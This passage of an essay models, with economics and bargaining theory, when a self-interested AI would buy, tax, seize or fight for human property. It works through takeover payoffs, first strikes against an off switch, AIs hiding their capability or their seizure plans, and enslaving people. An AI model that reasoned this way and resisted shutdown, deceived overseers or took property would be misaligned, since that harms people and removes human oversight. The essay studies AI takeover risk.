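The threat of seizure makes any asset less valuable to its owner. If a property earns *y* a year and the owner has a chance *q* of losing it each year, its value is roughly

*V* = *y* ÷ (*r* + *q*).

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a 5 per cent yearly risk of seizure halves the value of the wheat farm from 16,000 tonnes to 8,000. The farm still has a hundred hectares and grows as much wheat, as long as somebody keeps looking after it. A factory is different because somebody has to decide to build it. Suppose it costs 100 to build and earns 8 a year after repairs and replacement. The risk of seizure lowers its value from 160 to 80, which is less than it costs to build, so investors won't build it.

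This matters most to an AI that wants things people make. If the capacity to run AI agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, all the chips in the world today would provide 22 per cent of the capacity available in a year, and less than 5 per cent of the capacity available in two years. An AI that seized them all and frightened chip makers into stopping work might end up with fewer chips than it could have bought.

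An AI that could run the chip factories itself would lose less if seizures scared off investors. Under full automation, AIs would do the building, and human owners would contribute mainly by saving part of their income and deciding what to build with it. A dominant AI could make those decisions itself, but one AI among many would still depend on other owners, human or AI, who might stop investing if they thought their property would be seized next.

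Minerals are a mixed case, because a deposit is of little use until somebody finds it. *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"* (Çakır Melek, 2014) examines Venezuela, which nationalised its oil industry in 1975. Exploration had been falling since 1957. Companies that feared nationalisation pumped more oil and looked for less, so known reserves stopped growing and then shrank. In Çakır Melek's model of the industry, a sudden nationalisation would have been more disruptive at first but less costly in the long run. An AI that planned to seize oilfields or factories would therefore have a reason to keep its plans secret.

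### What governments choose to take

Governments have often seized the property of foreign companies, and their choices suggest what a powerful actor finds worth taking. In *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments*, Hajzler recorded seizures across all developing countries from 1993 to 2006 and added them to earlier data going back to 1960. Foreign companies were more vulnerable in industries based on natural resources, particularly mining. Seizures were rarer than in the 1970s but had become more common again since the mid-1990s.

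Hajzler (2011) notes in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* that utilities and banks have also been relatively vulnerable to expropriation. A power company is an easy target because it can't move its plant or take its customers elsewhere. Banks are a more surprising target because so much of their wealth consists of financial claims, but a government that seizes a bank usually controls the courts that make borrowers repay. An AI without that kind of authority couldn't count on getting much from a bank.

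The most detailed evidence is about oil. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They asked why governments seize oilfields. Private owners usually run the fields more efficiently, so a government should gain by leaving the companies in place and taxing them more when the oil price rises.

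Their model attributes this to a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them can't bind itself to keep it. The government both signs the contract and enforces it, so only its wish for future revenue from a well-run industry and any checks on its power keep it from seizing the company's assets. When the oil price is unusually high, the government would gain more by seizing them today than it would lose later.

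*High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, the researchers' VoxEU summary of an earlier version, compares the timing of 73 nationalisations of foreign oil producers between 1960 and 2002 with the oil price, measured against its long-run trend. It also uses two ratings of political institutions, one for limits on the head of government's power and one for democracy. Nationalisation was more likely when the price was high and institutions were weak. The results also held within countries, so the same country was more likely to seize oil companies in periods when its institutions were weaker.

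Most of the nationalisations took place in the 1970s, and they almost stopped when oil prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Since all countries faced much the same oil price, it is hard to separate its effect from that of other changes in the 1970s, such as the spread of nationalist politics. But seizures resumed when prices were high again in the 2000s, which makes coincidence less likely. In June 2007, for example, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon investments worth billions of dollars in Venezuela.

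This evidence supports the idea that a rise in the value of natural resources can make seizure attractive to self-interested AIs even when it is wasteful. Full automation could raise rents far more than the oil shocks of the 1970s did. But the model depends on a price that is high now and likely to fall, and automation would probably raise rents permanently. A lasting rise increases the future income from cooperation as well as the immediate gain from seizure, so the oil study can't show which would have the larger effect.

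Seizing oilfields also made them less productive. Çakır Melek measured barrels of oil per worker, relative to the United States, in the five years before and the five years after four seizures. With the year of the seizure set to 100, the average fell from 131 to 86 in Venezuela, 194 to 78 in Colombia, 159 to 75 in Peru and 38 to 27 in Algeria. Some of this decline may be because output per worker in the United States rose by around 30 per cent between 1976 and 1985.

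The loss of skilled foreigners seems to have been a large part of the problem. They held 98 per cent of the managerial and engineering jobs in Algeria's oil industry in 1962, but only 28 per cent in 1971. In Çakır Melek's model of Venezuela, nationalisation and the fear of it reduced the industry's profits by 65 per cent between 1961 and 1980. The government got all the remaining profits.

These losses suggest that property is hard to steal when the engineers who run it can leave and are hard to replace. If AIs could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, they could replace the engineers too. The oil was still in the ground, so a government with unlimited cheap engineers might have lost very little. Cheap AI labour therefore makes people less valuable to a conqueror and removes one of the main costs of running what the conqueror has taken. Until AI can do those jobs, the staff's ability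 to leave protects a company's property from seizure.

### Sites that AIs might prefer

AIs might want different places from the ones people value most. *AGI and War* predicts that the sea floor will be prime property because it offers geothermal energy, rich ores, plenty of coolant and easy access to data cables. The World Bank's wealth estimates leave out the high seas, deposits that nobody can yet mine at a profit, and solar, wind and geothermal resources. They therefore omit some of what AIs would want most, which AIs could often use without evicting anyone.

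Much human property might be nearly useless to AIs. Urban land is worth about as much as all the natural resources in the World Bank's estimate, largely because people pay to live and work near other people. An AI might prefer a sunny plain with a power line to the centre of Paris. Sites that people care little about are cheap, so stealing them saves little. If seizing and guarding a patch of desert would cost 3,000 tonnes and buying it would cost 2,000, the AI does better to buy it.

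These differences would protect people less as the AI economy grew. AIs might use up the best deserts and start bidding for the farmland that feeds people long before their solar farms covered as much land as the world's crops. The price of that farmland would then be high enough to make seizure tempting.

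## When fighting pays better than bargaining

An AI that found farmland expensive could threaten to seize it unless the owner accepted a lower price. In the farm example, buying the land took 16,000 tonnes, while seizing it took 3,000 if the AI lost no trust. An owner who was certain to lose the fight would do better to accept 2,000 tonnes than to end up with nothing, and the AI would save 1,000 tonnes compared with seizing the land. This would avoid a fight, but the owner would lose seven-eighths of the farm's value.

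Even if war always wastes more than peace, people might not keep their property. Some deal can leave both sides better off than fighting, but how much it leaves people depends on how each side would do in a fight.

### Fearon's bargaining model

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever go to war, since war destroys things both sides want. The two governments could instead agree beforehand on whatever division of territory the war would produce, and avoid the destruction.

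In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both do better under any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let the property be worth 1, let *p* be player A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of fighting to A and B. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to a fight, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *b* to a fight. The bargaining range lies between these limits, and its width is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of fighting.

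The result assumes that there is one true chance of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the two sides can divide what they want. Fearon doubts that indivisible goods explain many wars, because the parties can usually add money to the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Land, energy and chips are easy to divide, so indivisibility should matter little between humans and AIs.

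A sale can also happen under threat. The United States bought Louisiana from France, but Fearon notes that military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to negotiate.

### The most that humans could keep

Suppose humans own property worth 100 and an AI owns nothing. The AI would win a fight with probability 0.9. Fighting would destroy property worth 10 and cost the AI another 5. It is therefore worth

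0.9 × (100 − 10) − 5 = 76

to the AI, which will refuse any deal that gives it less. A peaceful deal can leave humans at most 24. Humans would expect 0.1 × 90 = 9 from a fight, minus their own costs, so both sides prefer any deal that leaves humans between 9 and 24. If they split the gain from peace equally, humans keep 16.5. If the AI can make one final offer, humans keep little more than 9.

If *W* is the value of the property, *D* the damage and *C* the AI's own costs, the most that humans can keep is

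(1 − *p*) · *W* + *p* · *D* + *C*.

In the example, this consists of 10 for the chance that the AI loses, 9 for the expected damage to its winnings, and 5 for its costs. All three would shrink as the AI got better at fighting.

| AI's chance of winning | Damage | AI's own costs | Value of fighting to the AI | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 76 | 24 |
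| 99% | 10 | 5 | 84.1 | 15.9 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.5 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 99.75 | 0.25 |

If an AI were certain to win, fighting would lose it only what the damage destroyed and what it spent on the fight. This is the basis for the claim that an AI would pay humans no more than it would cost to remove them. The claim is correct for a self-interested AI that gets nothing else from people, if the cost of removing them includes the risk of failure.

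Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, derives a similar limit from a model in which humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An indifferent AI gives humans a share for two reasons. It may produce less without them, and they may be able to damage it if talks fail. If the AI could make a fraction *θ* of its output alone, and humans could destroy a fraction *γ*, the share it concedes is always below

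1 − *θ* + *γ*.

Mohseni compares this with the share that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, they need a tenth of the total. An AI that could make 80 per cent of its output alone and feared 2 per cent damage might concede up to 22 per cent, which leaves room for a deal that benefits people. If it could make 95 per cent alone, it would concede at most 7 per cent. The two sides could still agree peacefully, but people would be worse off than if AI had never existed.

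A fixed threat of damage also protects less property as the AI becomes more productive. Suppose a fully independent AI could make 100 units from all the world's resources and humans could cause 5 units of damage. The AI would concede at most 5 per cent of the resources. If it could make 10,000 units, it would concede at most 0.05 per cent to avoid the same damage. That share of today's cropland is about one square metre per person, far less than the 120 square metres that might feed someone on food made with solar electricity.

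Mohseni assumes that people's ability to cause damage won't keep pace with AI output. That seems likely for most kinds of damage, though less certain if AIs concentrate their wealth in fragile data centres. Mohseni also considers the objection that, with growth, supporting people will take only a small share of AIs' resources. He replies, much as Yudkowsky does about sunlight, that an indifferent AI won't give up even a small amount for nothing in return.

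Payment would go mainly to people with leverage over the AI. If several identical groups can each supply what an AI needs, the AI can play them off against each other until none of them gains from a deal. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group controls the chips and their supply chain. Its members stay better off than they were before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else needs the AI's goodwill much sooner to stay better off.

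### Why the two sides might misjudge each other

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies Fearon's model to AIs that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. Goldstein sets aside much stronger AIs because their conflict with humans would be like people stepping on ant-hills, which models of strategic conflict don't cover. In the last row of the table above, a peaceful deal still exists, but it gives humans almost nothing. Goldstein's reasons for expecting war therefore matter most while a fight would still badly harm both sides.

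Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win a fight. In the main example, the AI will leave humans no more than 24. If humans think the AI has only an even chance of winning, they expect 45 from a fight, before subtracting their own costs, so they turn the offer down. Ignoring those costs, no deal is possible if humans put the AI's chance of winning below about 73 per cent.

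Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of winning a war, and nobody has fought a war against AIs. Some weapons that kill people would do nothing to software. AIs and humans may also draw different conclusions from the same data, and some people may refuse to believe that an AI can bargain at all.

Fearon argues that ignorance alone can't explain a war between rational parties, since they could tell each other what they know. But each side can gain by bluffing or hiding its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. A historian whom Fearon cites suggests that Japan's secrecy may have been one reason.

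An AI might find it hard to prove its strength without using it. If it showed people how it could shut down a power grid, they could close the security hole. It might also prefer to look weak. Mohseni considers a case where humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs aren't too common. If continuing is worth *V* to the AI and tests catch it hiding with probability *η*, it hides its capability whenever it loses less than (1 − *η*) · *V* by doing so. With *V* at 100 and a 30 per cent chance of detection, it would give up as much as 70 to seem harmless. A well-meaning AI that valued continuing would do the same, so hiding would not be evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

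### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Even if both sides knew their exact odds of winning a fight, they might face the same commitment problem as governments and oil companies. The AI could offer a fair deal today but have no reason to keep it once it was stronger.

Suppose the disputed property yields 10 a year and a payoff next year counts 0.9 times as much as one today (the discount factor), so the property is worth 100 in total. If humans tried to switch the AI off now, they would succeed with probability 0.8. Whether or not they succeeded, they would lose 10 in the fight and the AI would lose 5. Fighting is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to humans and 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 to the AI. Both would do better with a lasting deal that gave humans 75 and the AI 25.

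By next year, however, the AI's chance of winning will have risen from 20 to 90 per cent. Fighting will then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to humans, so they will have to accept whatever the AI leaves them. Before then, the AI can give them at most all of this year's income, which is 10. Attacking now is worth 70 to humans, so they will attack, even though both sides would have preferred the lasting deal.

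In Fearon's general version, the declining side attacks if

*δ* · *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c* · (1 − *δ*)²,

where *δ* is the discount factor, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and *c* is the declining side's cost of fighting, measured in years of income from the property. Here the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 0.01. Humans would attack even if the AI's chance were going to rise only from 20 to 24 per cent.

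An economy that depended on AI might lose far more than a year's income by switching it off. But with a rise to 90 per cent, humans in this example would attack at any cost below 70, even if they didn't expect the AI to attack them. Fearon points out that a declining power fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. German leaders feared this in 1914 as Russia grew stronger. For human landowners, the later peace might mean selling a farm for almost nothing.

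Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that Fearon treated separately. Goldstein expects such shifts in AI because more data and computing power make AI systems more capable, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs can help improve other AIs. If power shifted more gradually, the weaker side would have less reason to fight immediately.

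A large advantage from striking first can also prevent a stable peace. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No deal is safe if the gain from attacking first exceeds the combined costs of fighting. If the AI would win 90 per cent of the time when it struck first and 60 per cent when humans did, striking first would be worth 30 out of 100, twice the combined costs of 15 in the last example. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because the loser may not survive to retaliate. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages between states are rarely this large and mostly make other disputes harder to settle. The advantage might be larger between humans and an AI with an off switch than between any two states.

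*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a reward *r* each period and has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down each period. With a discount factor of 0.99, cooperation is worth *r* ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50*r*. If the AI takes over, it earns nothing in the first period but *r* in every later one, which is worth 99*r* minus any further losses from the takeover. It therefore gains unless those further losses exceed about 49*r*. A less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9, would be slightly worse off taking over even if it had no further losses.

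The AI in this model gains only safety from shutdown, not land or machines, and if humans never shut it down, it would always do better to cooperate. Saklakov concludes that there can be no stable peace if an AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, because humans who understand this will try to shut it down first. The model assumes that takeovers always succeed. If failure meant shutdown, the patient AI would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success, even if it lost nothing by the attempt itself.

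Each side could try to make its promises believable. Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. An AI might hand over chips or accept limits on copying itself. But bargains over off switches and self-improvement change who is stronger, and Goldstein expects compromise on them to be unusually difficult. Mohseni adds that any device for enforcing a deal must still bind an AI that may later be smart enough to get around it, so humans should build such devices while they can still halt the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts that a deal with an AI bent on preserving itself would probably last only until the AI was able to take over. The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs would have to survive the same shift in power.

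If a war did start, it could be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare cities or avoid certain weapons because these rules are focal points, which each side follows because it expects the other to. Goldstein describes a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if they fight a limited war and 0.1 if they fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. AIs may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return. Without such limits, a war would be more destructive, though that prospect would also give both sides more reason to avoid one.

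### Whether human property would be too small to fight over

Some writers expect AIs to become so rich that they would have little interest in human property. As Mohseni notes, Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Life after work*, has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

Suppose an AI already owns 99 of the world's 100 units of wealth, humans own the last one, and the AI loses everything if it tries to seize that unit and fails. Even if fighting costs nothing, the attempt pays only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent, because the AI risks 99 units to gain one. An AI that owns nothing has no wealth to lose, so it gains from any attempt whose expected winnings exceed the cost of fighting.

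In this calculation, the hundredth unit is worth as much to the AI as the first. If wealth has diminishing returns, the last unit adds less, and the AI will accept less risk to get it. The table adds two such cases. In the first, the AI's satisfaction grows with the square root of its wealth, so it needs four times the wealth to be twice as satisfied. In the second, the AI is easily satisfied, and each 10 units add only about a third as much satisfaction as the 10 before.

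| Wealth the AI already owns, out of 100 | Highest acceptable chance of failure, no diminishing returns | Square root | Easily satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| 50 | 50% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 90 | 10% | 5% | 0.008% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

Diminishing returns can also make a poor AI easier to buy off. An AI that owned nothing and had an even chance of winning all 100 units would demand 50 to settle if it had no diminishing returns, 25 in the square-root case and only 7 if it were easily satisfied. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs to prefer, for instance, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. They think AIs could trust offers of payment if people had a long record of honoring them, and they suggest that a similar dislike of risk helps explain why humans rarely try to take over the world.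 Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes growing interest among safety researchers in offering AIs money or computing power for honest work.

However, even an AI that dislikes risk will seize resources when doing so is safe enough. With a 99 per cent chance of winning everything, the square-root AI would demand 98 units and the easily satisfied one 46. If an AI were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would take everything as long as it valued the last unit at all. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* notes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily, and that an AI's choice becomes much more complicated without it. The small-share argument relies just as heavily on takeover being risky.

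It also assumes that failure would ruin the AI. An AI with copies and property in many places might lose only a tenth of its wealth in a failed attempt. If it held 99 units and had no diminishing returns, it could accept a 9 per cent chance of failure. It might reduce the risk further by taking human property a little at a time.

Even if AIs together owned 99 per cent of everything, each AI might not be rich. If 990 AIs owned a tenth of a unit each and humans owned the remaining unit, an AI that tried to take and keep all of the humans' unit would gain on average even if it expected to fail nine times out of ten. On the wheat island, AI workers never became rich because they earned only their running costs. The argument works best if AIs grow rich honestly before they are strong enough to steal. The other AIs might punish the thief because they feared the precedent, but that would be a separate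 reason for restraint.

The absolute size of what humans own matters as well as their share. Let *A* be the AI's wealth, *H* the humans' wealth, *f* the chance of failure and *C* the cost of the fight, including damage. Without diminishing returns, seizing pays when

(1 − *f*) · *H* − *C* > *f* · *A*.

Suppose an AI owns 99 units of wealth and humans own 1. Seizing the human share would cost the AI 5 units, with a 0.5 per cent chance of failing and losing everything it owns. The AI would be spending 5 units to gain at most 1. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the shares and the cost of fighting stayed the same, humans would own 1,000 units. The AI could then expect to gain 995 units from seizure, against a cost of 5 and an expected loss of 495 from its own wealth. Seizure would be profitable, even though humans still owned only 1 per cent of the total.

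Growth on this scale is possible if land rents rise as they did on the wheat island. Rent there rose about 4,000-fold, so even 1 per cent of the land eventually earned about 40 times what the whole island had earned at the start. The cost of a fight might rise too, but it would continue to protect human property only if it kept up with the property's value. Diminishing returns would slow the growth in what an AI gains from seizing that property. If an AI's satisfaction grew with the square root of its wealth, a thousandfold increase in everyone's wealth would raise the satisfaction it got from taking the humans' share only about 32-fold.

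Finally, an AI might fight to remove a threat rather than to gain property. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if defending itself forever would cost more than trying to eliminate its enemy. Suppose humans own 2 units but are dangerous enough that an AI spends 1 unit a year on guards. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, paying for guards forever is equivalent to paying 20 units today, so removing the humans and taking their property would be worth 22 units to the AI, before subtracting the cost of the fight. If people gave up their weapons, the AI would have less reason to attack them, but they would also lose their means of making seizure expensive.

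## Whether a dominant AI would keep humans productive

Even if humans could not harm an AI, it might let them keep some property if their future output were worth more to it than everything it could take at once. The economist Henry Thompson explores this possibility in four models, each giving humans fewer ways to protect themselves than the last. In all four, a self-interested AI wants zinc, which humans own and produce.

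### Punishing theft or moving away

In the first model, the AI either buys or steals zinc, and humans then decide whether to punish it. They might fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather buy than be punished. It therefore buys if the threat of punishment is credible. The threat is credible only if humans would be better off punishing a theft than tolerating it.

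Suppose humans must spend 15 to recover stolen zinc and punish the thief. They will punish a theft of 20 but not a theft of 10, so the AI can safely steal 10. Thompson accepts this on the grounds that societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. In practice, humans might punish even a small theft to discourage the next one, but this model has only one theft. The threat of punishment would protect an idle landowner as well as a busy worker, because the AI is deterred by the penalty, not by the loss of human output.

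The other three models assume the AI is too strong to punish. In the second, several equally strong AIs each dominate a territory. Humans can't resist the local AI, but they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the local AI takes everything, the humans leave for good and its income falls, so it may do better to take little enough that they stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by robbing them less.

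Thompson assumes that the rival takes less, for instance because it wants less zinc or is kinder. The protection also depends on what people can take with them. An engineer can leave, and a shipment of chips can be moved, but a wheat farm cannot. Threatening to leave would help the farm's owner only if the farm would yield less without them. Rival AIs would also compete only for people who bring or produce more than they consume. Someone who arrived without property, did work worth 8 tonnes of wheat a year and ate 10 would be a burden to any AI that took them in.

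### Roving and stationary bandits

In the third model, humans can't leave, perhaps because the AIs collude or one has become far stronger than the rest. Thompson takes the reasoning from *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), in which Olson examined why people had put up with warlords. In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, but he also defeated a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people there apparently much preferred Feng, although he robbed them continuously and a roving bandit would soon have moved on.

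A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, so people in his path have little reason to produce anything he could steal. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can collect more over the years by regularly taking a share small enough that people still have a reason to work and save. Olson uses the term "encompassing interest" for such a ruler's stake in what his subjects produce. A ruler who receives a third of any extra income will pay for roads or policing as long as each unit he spends raises the country's income by at least three. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

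A self-interested ruler who keeps people productive still takes as much as he can. Suppose people would produce 100 units if nobody taxed them, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. At a rate of 50 per cent they produce 50 and pay 25. At 60 per cent they produce 40 and pay only 24. The ruler therefore stops at 50 per cent, which leaves people 25 units, a quarter of what they could have had without him.

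Thompson turns this into a choice between taxing and stealing. Let *S* be the AI's haul in the year it first steals everything, *s* now its yearly haul after that, *T* the yearly tax it could collect instead, and *δ* its discount factor. Taxing for ever is worth

*T* ÷ (1 − *δ*),

and stealing is worth

*S* + *δs* ÷ (1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) shows that taxing is at least as good when *T* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*S* + *δs*, or

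*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose the AI could steal 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, or collect 40 a year in tax. The condition becomes 90*δ* ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.67. Taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190 at a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 80 and 110 at a discount factor of 0.5.

### How patient an AI would be

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could make a powerful AI more destructive, though some safety researchers have suggested such training as a way to make AIs less power-seeking.

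But an AI that expects to live for a long time may still want resources early. A discount factor of 0.67 is equivalent to an interest rate of 50 per cent a year. If an AI could double its resources every year by investing in chips and factories, a unit received next year would be worth only half a unit today, even if the AI cared equally about every future year. Its discount factor would then be 0.5, which is low enough that it would steal in the example. Returns that high are most plausible during a rapid build-up of AI and robots, and they would fall as land and energy ran short.

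Fear of losing power has the same effect. If an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 had a 30 per cent chance each year of being overthrown, it would value next year's taxes at only 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 of this year's, just low enough to make it steal. Olson likewise argues that a ruler who thinks only of the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. He calls the confiscations, unpaid debts and debased coins of past monarchs and dictators "almost beyond counting".

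Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts that stationary bandits are much better than roving ones, because Olson's argument assumes that rulers maximise profit, and rulers such as Stalin and Mao did not. A self-interested AI might fit this assumption better than they did if it wanted resources and judged its own interests well.

Thompson adds that an AI might limit its own power to encourage people to produce more. If a promise never to take more than 30 per cent persuaded people to produce 150 units instead of 100, the AI would collect 45 units instead of 40. But people would have to believe the promise, which is the same commitment problem that oil companies faced with governments. Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, traces this problem to the lack of an outside body that could hold the powerful to an agreement. An AI that no human could punish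 might earn some trust by keeping its word for many years, but people would have reason to worry whenever its circumstances changed.

### Land that needs no owner

In the example, stealing cuts the AI's yearly haul from 100 to 10 because people stop producing. Land, however, keeps producing when its owner loses it. If the whole haul were rent and the land yielded as much without its owners, *s* would equal *S* and the condition would become 0 ≥ *S* − *T*. This is false whenever the tax leaves the owners anything, so the AI would steal no matter how patient it was.

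Most real hauls would combine income from human work with rent. In the table, the first haul stays at 100 and the tax at 40. After a theft, income from human work falls by 90% and rent stays the same.

| Share of the haul that is rent | Yearly haul after stealing | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes | Equivalent interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 10% | 19 | 0.74 | 35% |
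| 20% | 28 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 30% | 37 | 0.95 | 5% |
| A third or more | 40 or more | None | None |

If rent makes up at least a third of what the AI steals, the AI collects at least as much every year after stealing as it would have collected in tax, so taxing is not the better choice however patient the AI is. Thompson concludes that humans face the worst outcome only if the AI is impatient and they can neither punish nor escape it. That conclusion holds only if human effort supplies enough of what the AI wants.

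The AI could also seize the land and tax the workers. A tax on land rent doesn't reduce the amount of land, so the rate that raises the most revenue is 100 per cent, which leaves the owner nothing. Owners might keep some of the rent if they improved or managed the land better than an AI could, or if seizing the land would frighten people into working and saving less.

On the wheat island, where total wages had fallen to 800 tonnes a year, an AI would prefer taxing the inhabitants to seizing the land only if taxes brought in more than the rent. Taxes that high would leave the hundred inhabitants less than 8 tonnes each, too little to live on.

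Thompson argues that comparative advantage would give human output value. The AI might leave zinc to humans because its processing power has more valuable uses, such as interstellar engineering. But as with the baker's field and oven, that advantage guarantees humans very little once AIs can use the same land and machines. *Wages under superintelligence* concludes that if AIs outbid people for machines and other capital, human workers would earn only what they could produce with their bare hands. An AI would therefore collect very little by taxing them.

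*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a different way that human labour restrains an AI. In its model, an AI diverts some of its capacity from a firm's business to a goal of its own. Labour and AI services are complements, so firms that get less useful work from AI want fewer employees, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI services more valuable. If the AI benefits from the firm's success, for example because revenue pays for its computing power, it has less reason to divert more capacity. The effect would fade as human labour became a negligible part of production.

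### Enslavement

Thompson treats enslavement as another form of encompassing interest, in which the AI owns what people produce and doesn't pay them a market price for it. A patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education when these increased human output by more than they cost, and would avoid torture that made people less productive. Thompson calls the AI's self-interest "a shield against gratuitous cruelty", though self-interest would not prevent cruelty that made people work harder.

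By the same calculation, the AI would have no reason to feed people who are too old or ill to work, and it might not raise children either. Suppose a person consumes 10 tonnes of wheat a year from birth and produces 15 a year between the ages of 18 and 63. The AI gains 5 tonnes a year from each working adult. But at an interest rate of 5 per cent, raising a child to 18 takes about 117 tonnes in present value, and the later surplus is worth only about 37. The AI would keep its present workers and let the population die out. Raising children would break even only if each adult produced about 26 tonnes a year.

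Olson notes that slavery was almost unknown among hunter-gatherers because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own food to be worth guarding. People in a fully automated economy might be of just as little use to a slave-owner. But hunter-gatherers who spared their neighbours could also leave them their land, whereas an AI might want people's land.

### Payment in advance

An AI that has only one chance to take from humans gains nothing by encouraging their future production. Thompson's fourth model deals with this case. His solution comes from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans of traders, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled from near the Angolan coast to buy ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villages in the interior. The traders controlled the supply of guns and could leave before anyone caught them,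 so they could often have robbed the villagers.

The villagers protected themselves by keeping little in stock, so a caravan that came to plunder would find hardly anything worth stealing. Traders who wanted ivory had to pay first and come back for it months or even years later. They paid in cloth, alcohol and tobacco, which the villagers used up before anyone could steal them back. A trader who was owed ivory also had a reason to protect the villagers from other caravans.

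In Thompson's version, humans produce just enough zinc for themselves and offer to make more for an AI that pays in advance. Let *E* be what the AI gains from the trade, *I* what it earns by ignoring humans and using its effort elsewhere, and *β* its discount factor for the wait until delivery. It pays in advance when

*βE* ≥ *I*.

If the trade is worth 50 and ignoring humans is worth 20, the AI pays the advance as long as its discount factor is at least 0.4. Humans then deliver the zinc, because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. The model leaves out the work humans would save by breaking their promise. If avoiding that work were worth more to them than what the AI could take, they would be tempted to keep the advance and deliver nothing, and the AI would have no reason to pay it.

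By Thompson's own payoffs, humans in this model who are paid in advance get as much as they would from ordinary trade, while those taxed by a patient AI get nothing in return. Yet he describes the first group as worse off. An AI that needs something only people can make, and can't force them to make it, has to treat them rather well.

Land is again a problem for Thompson's argument, which assumes that an AI gains less by robbing people who live at subsistence than by ignoring them. That is reasonable if they own only a small store of zinc. But if they live on land that yields 800 tonnes of wheat a year, the AI will take it, because the land is valuable however little they produce.

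Leeson found a similar limit in Africa. Caravans could seize slaves and livestock on the spot, so trading on credit did little to protect villages whose wealth consisted mainly of these. Reports of credit are rare before 1850 and common afterwards, when ivory, rubber and wax were replacing slaves as the main trade. This fits Leeson's explanation, but the evidence comes mainly from about twenty European travellers, and long elephant hunts might have required advance payment even without a threat of robbery. Villages that couldn't hide their wealth also demanded tribute before they would trade, and the tribute patient traders paid partly made up for what impatient ones stole.

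The forest had rubber and elephants before any trader arrived, but the traders lacked people to collect the rubber and hunt the elephants, and the villagers could refuse to do so. A caravan with enough cheap workers of its own would not have needed the villagers. With cheap AI labour, a self-interested AI would not need human workers either.

### Paying an AI to limit the harm it does

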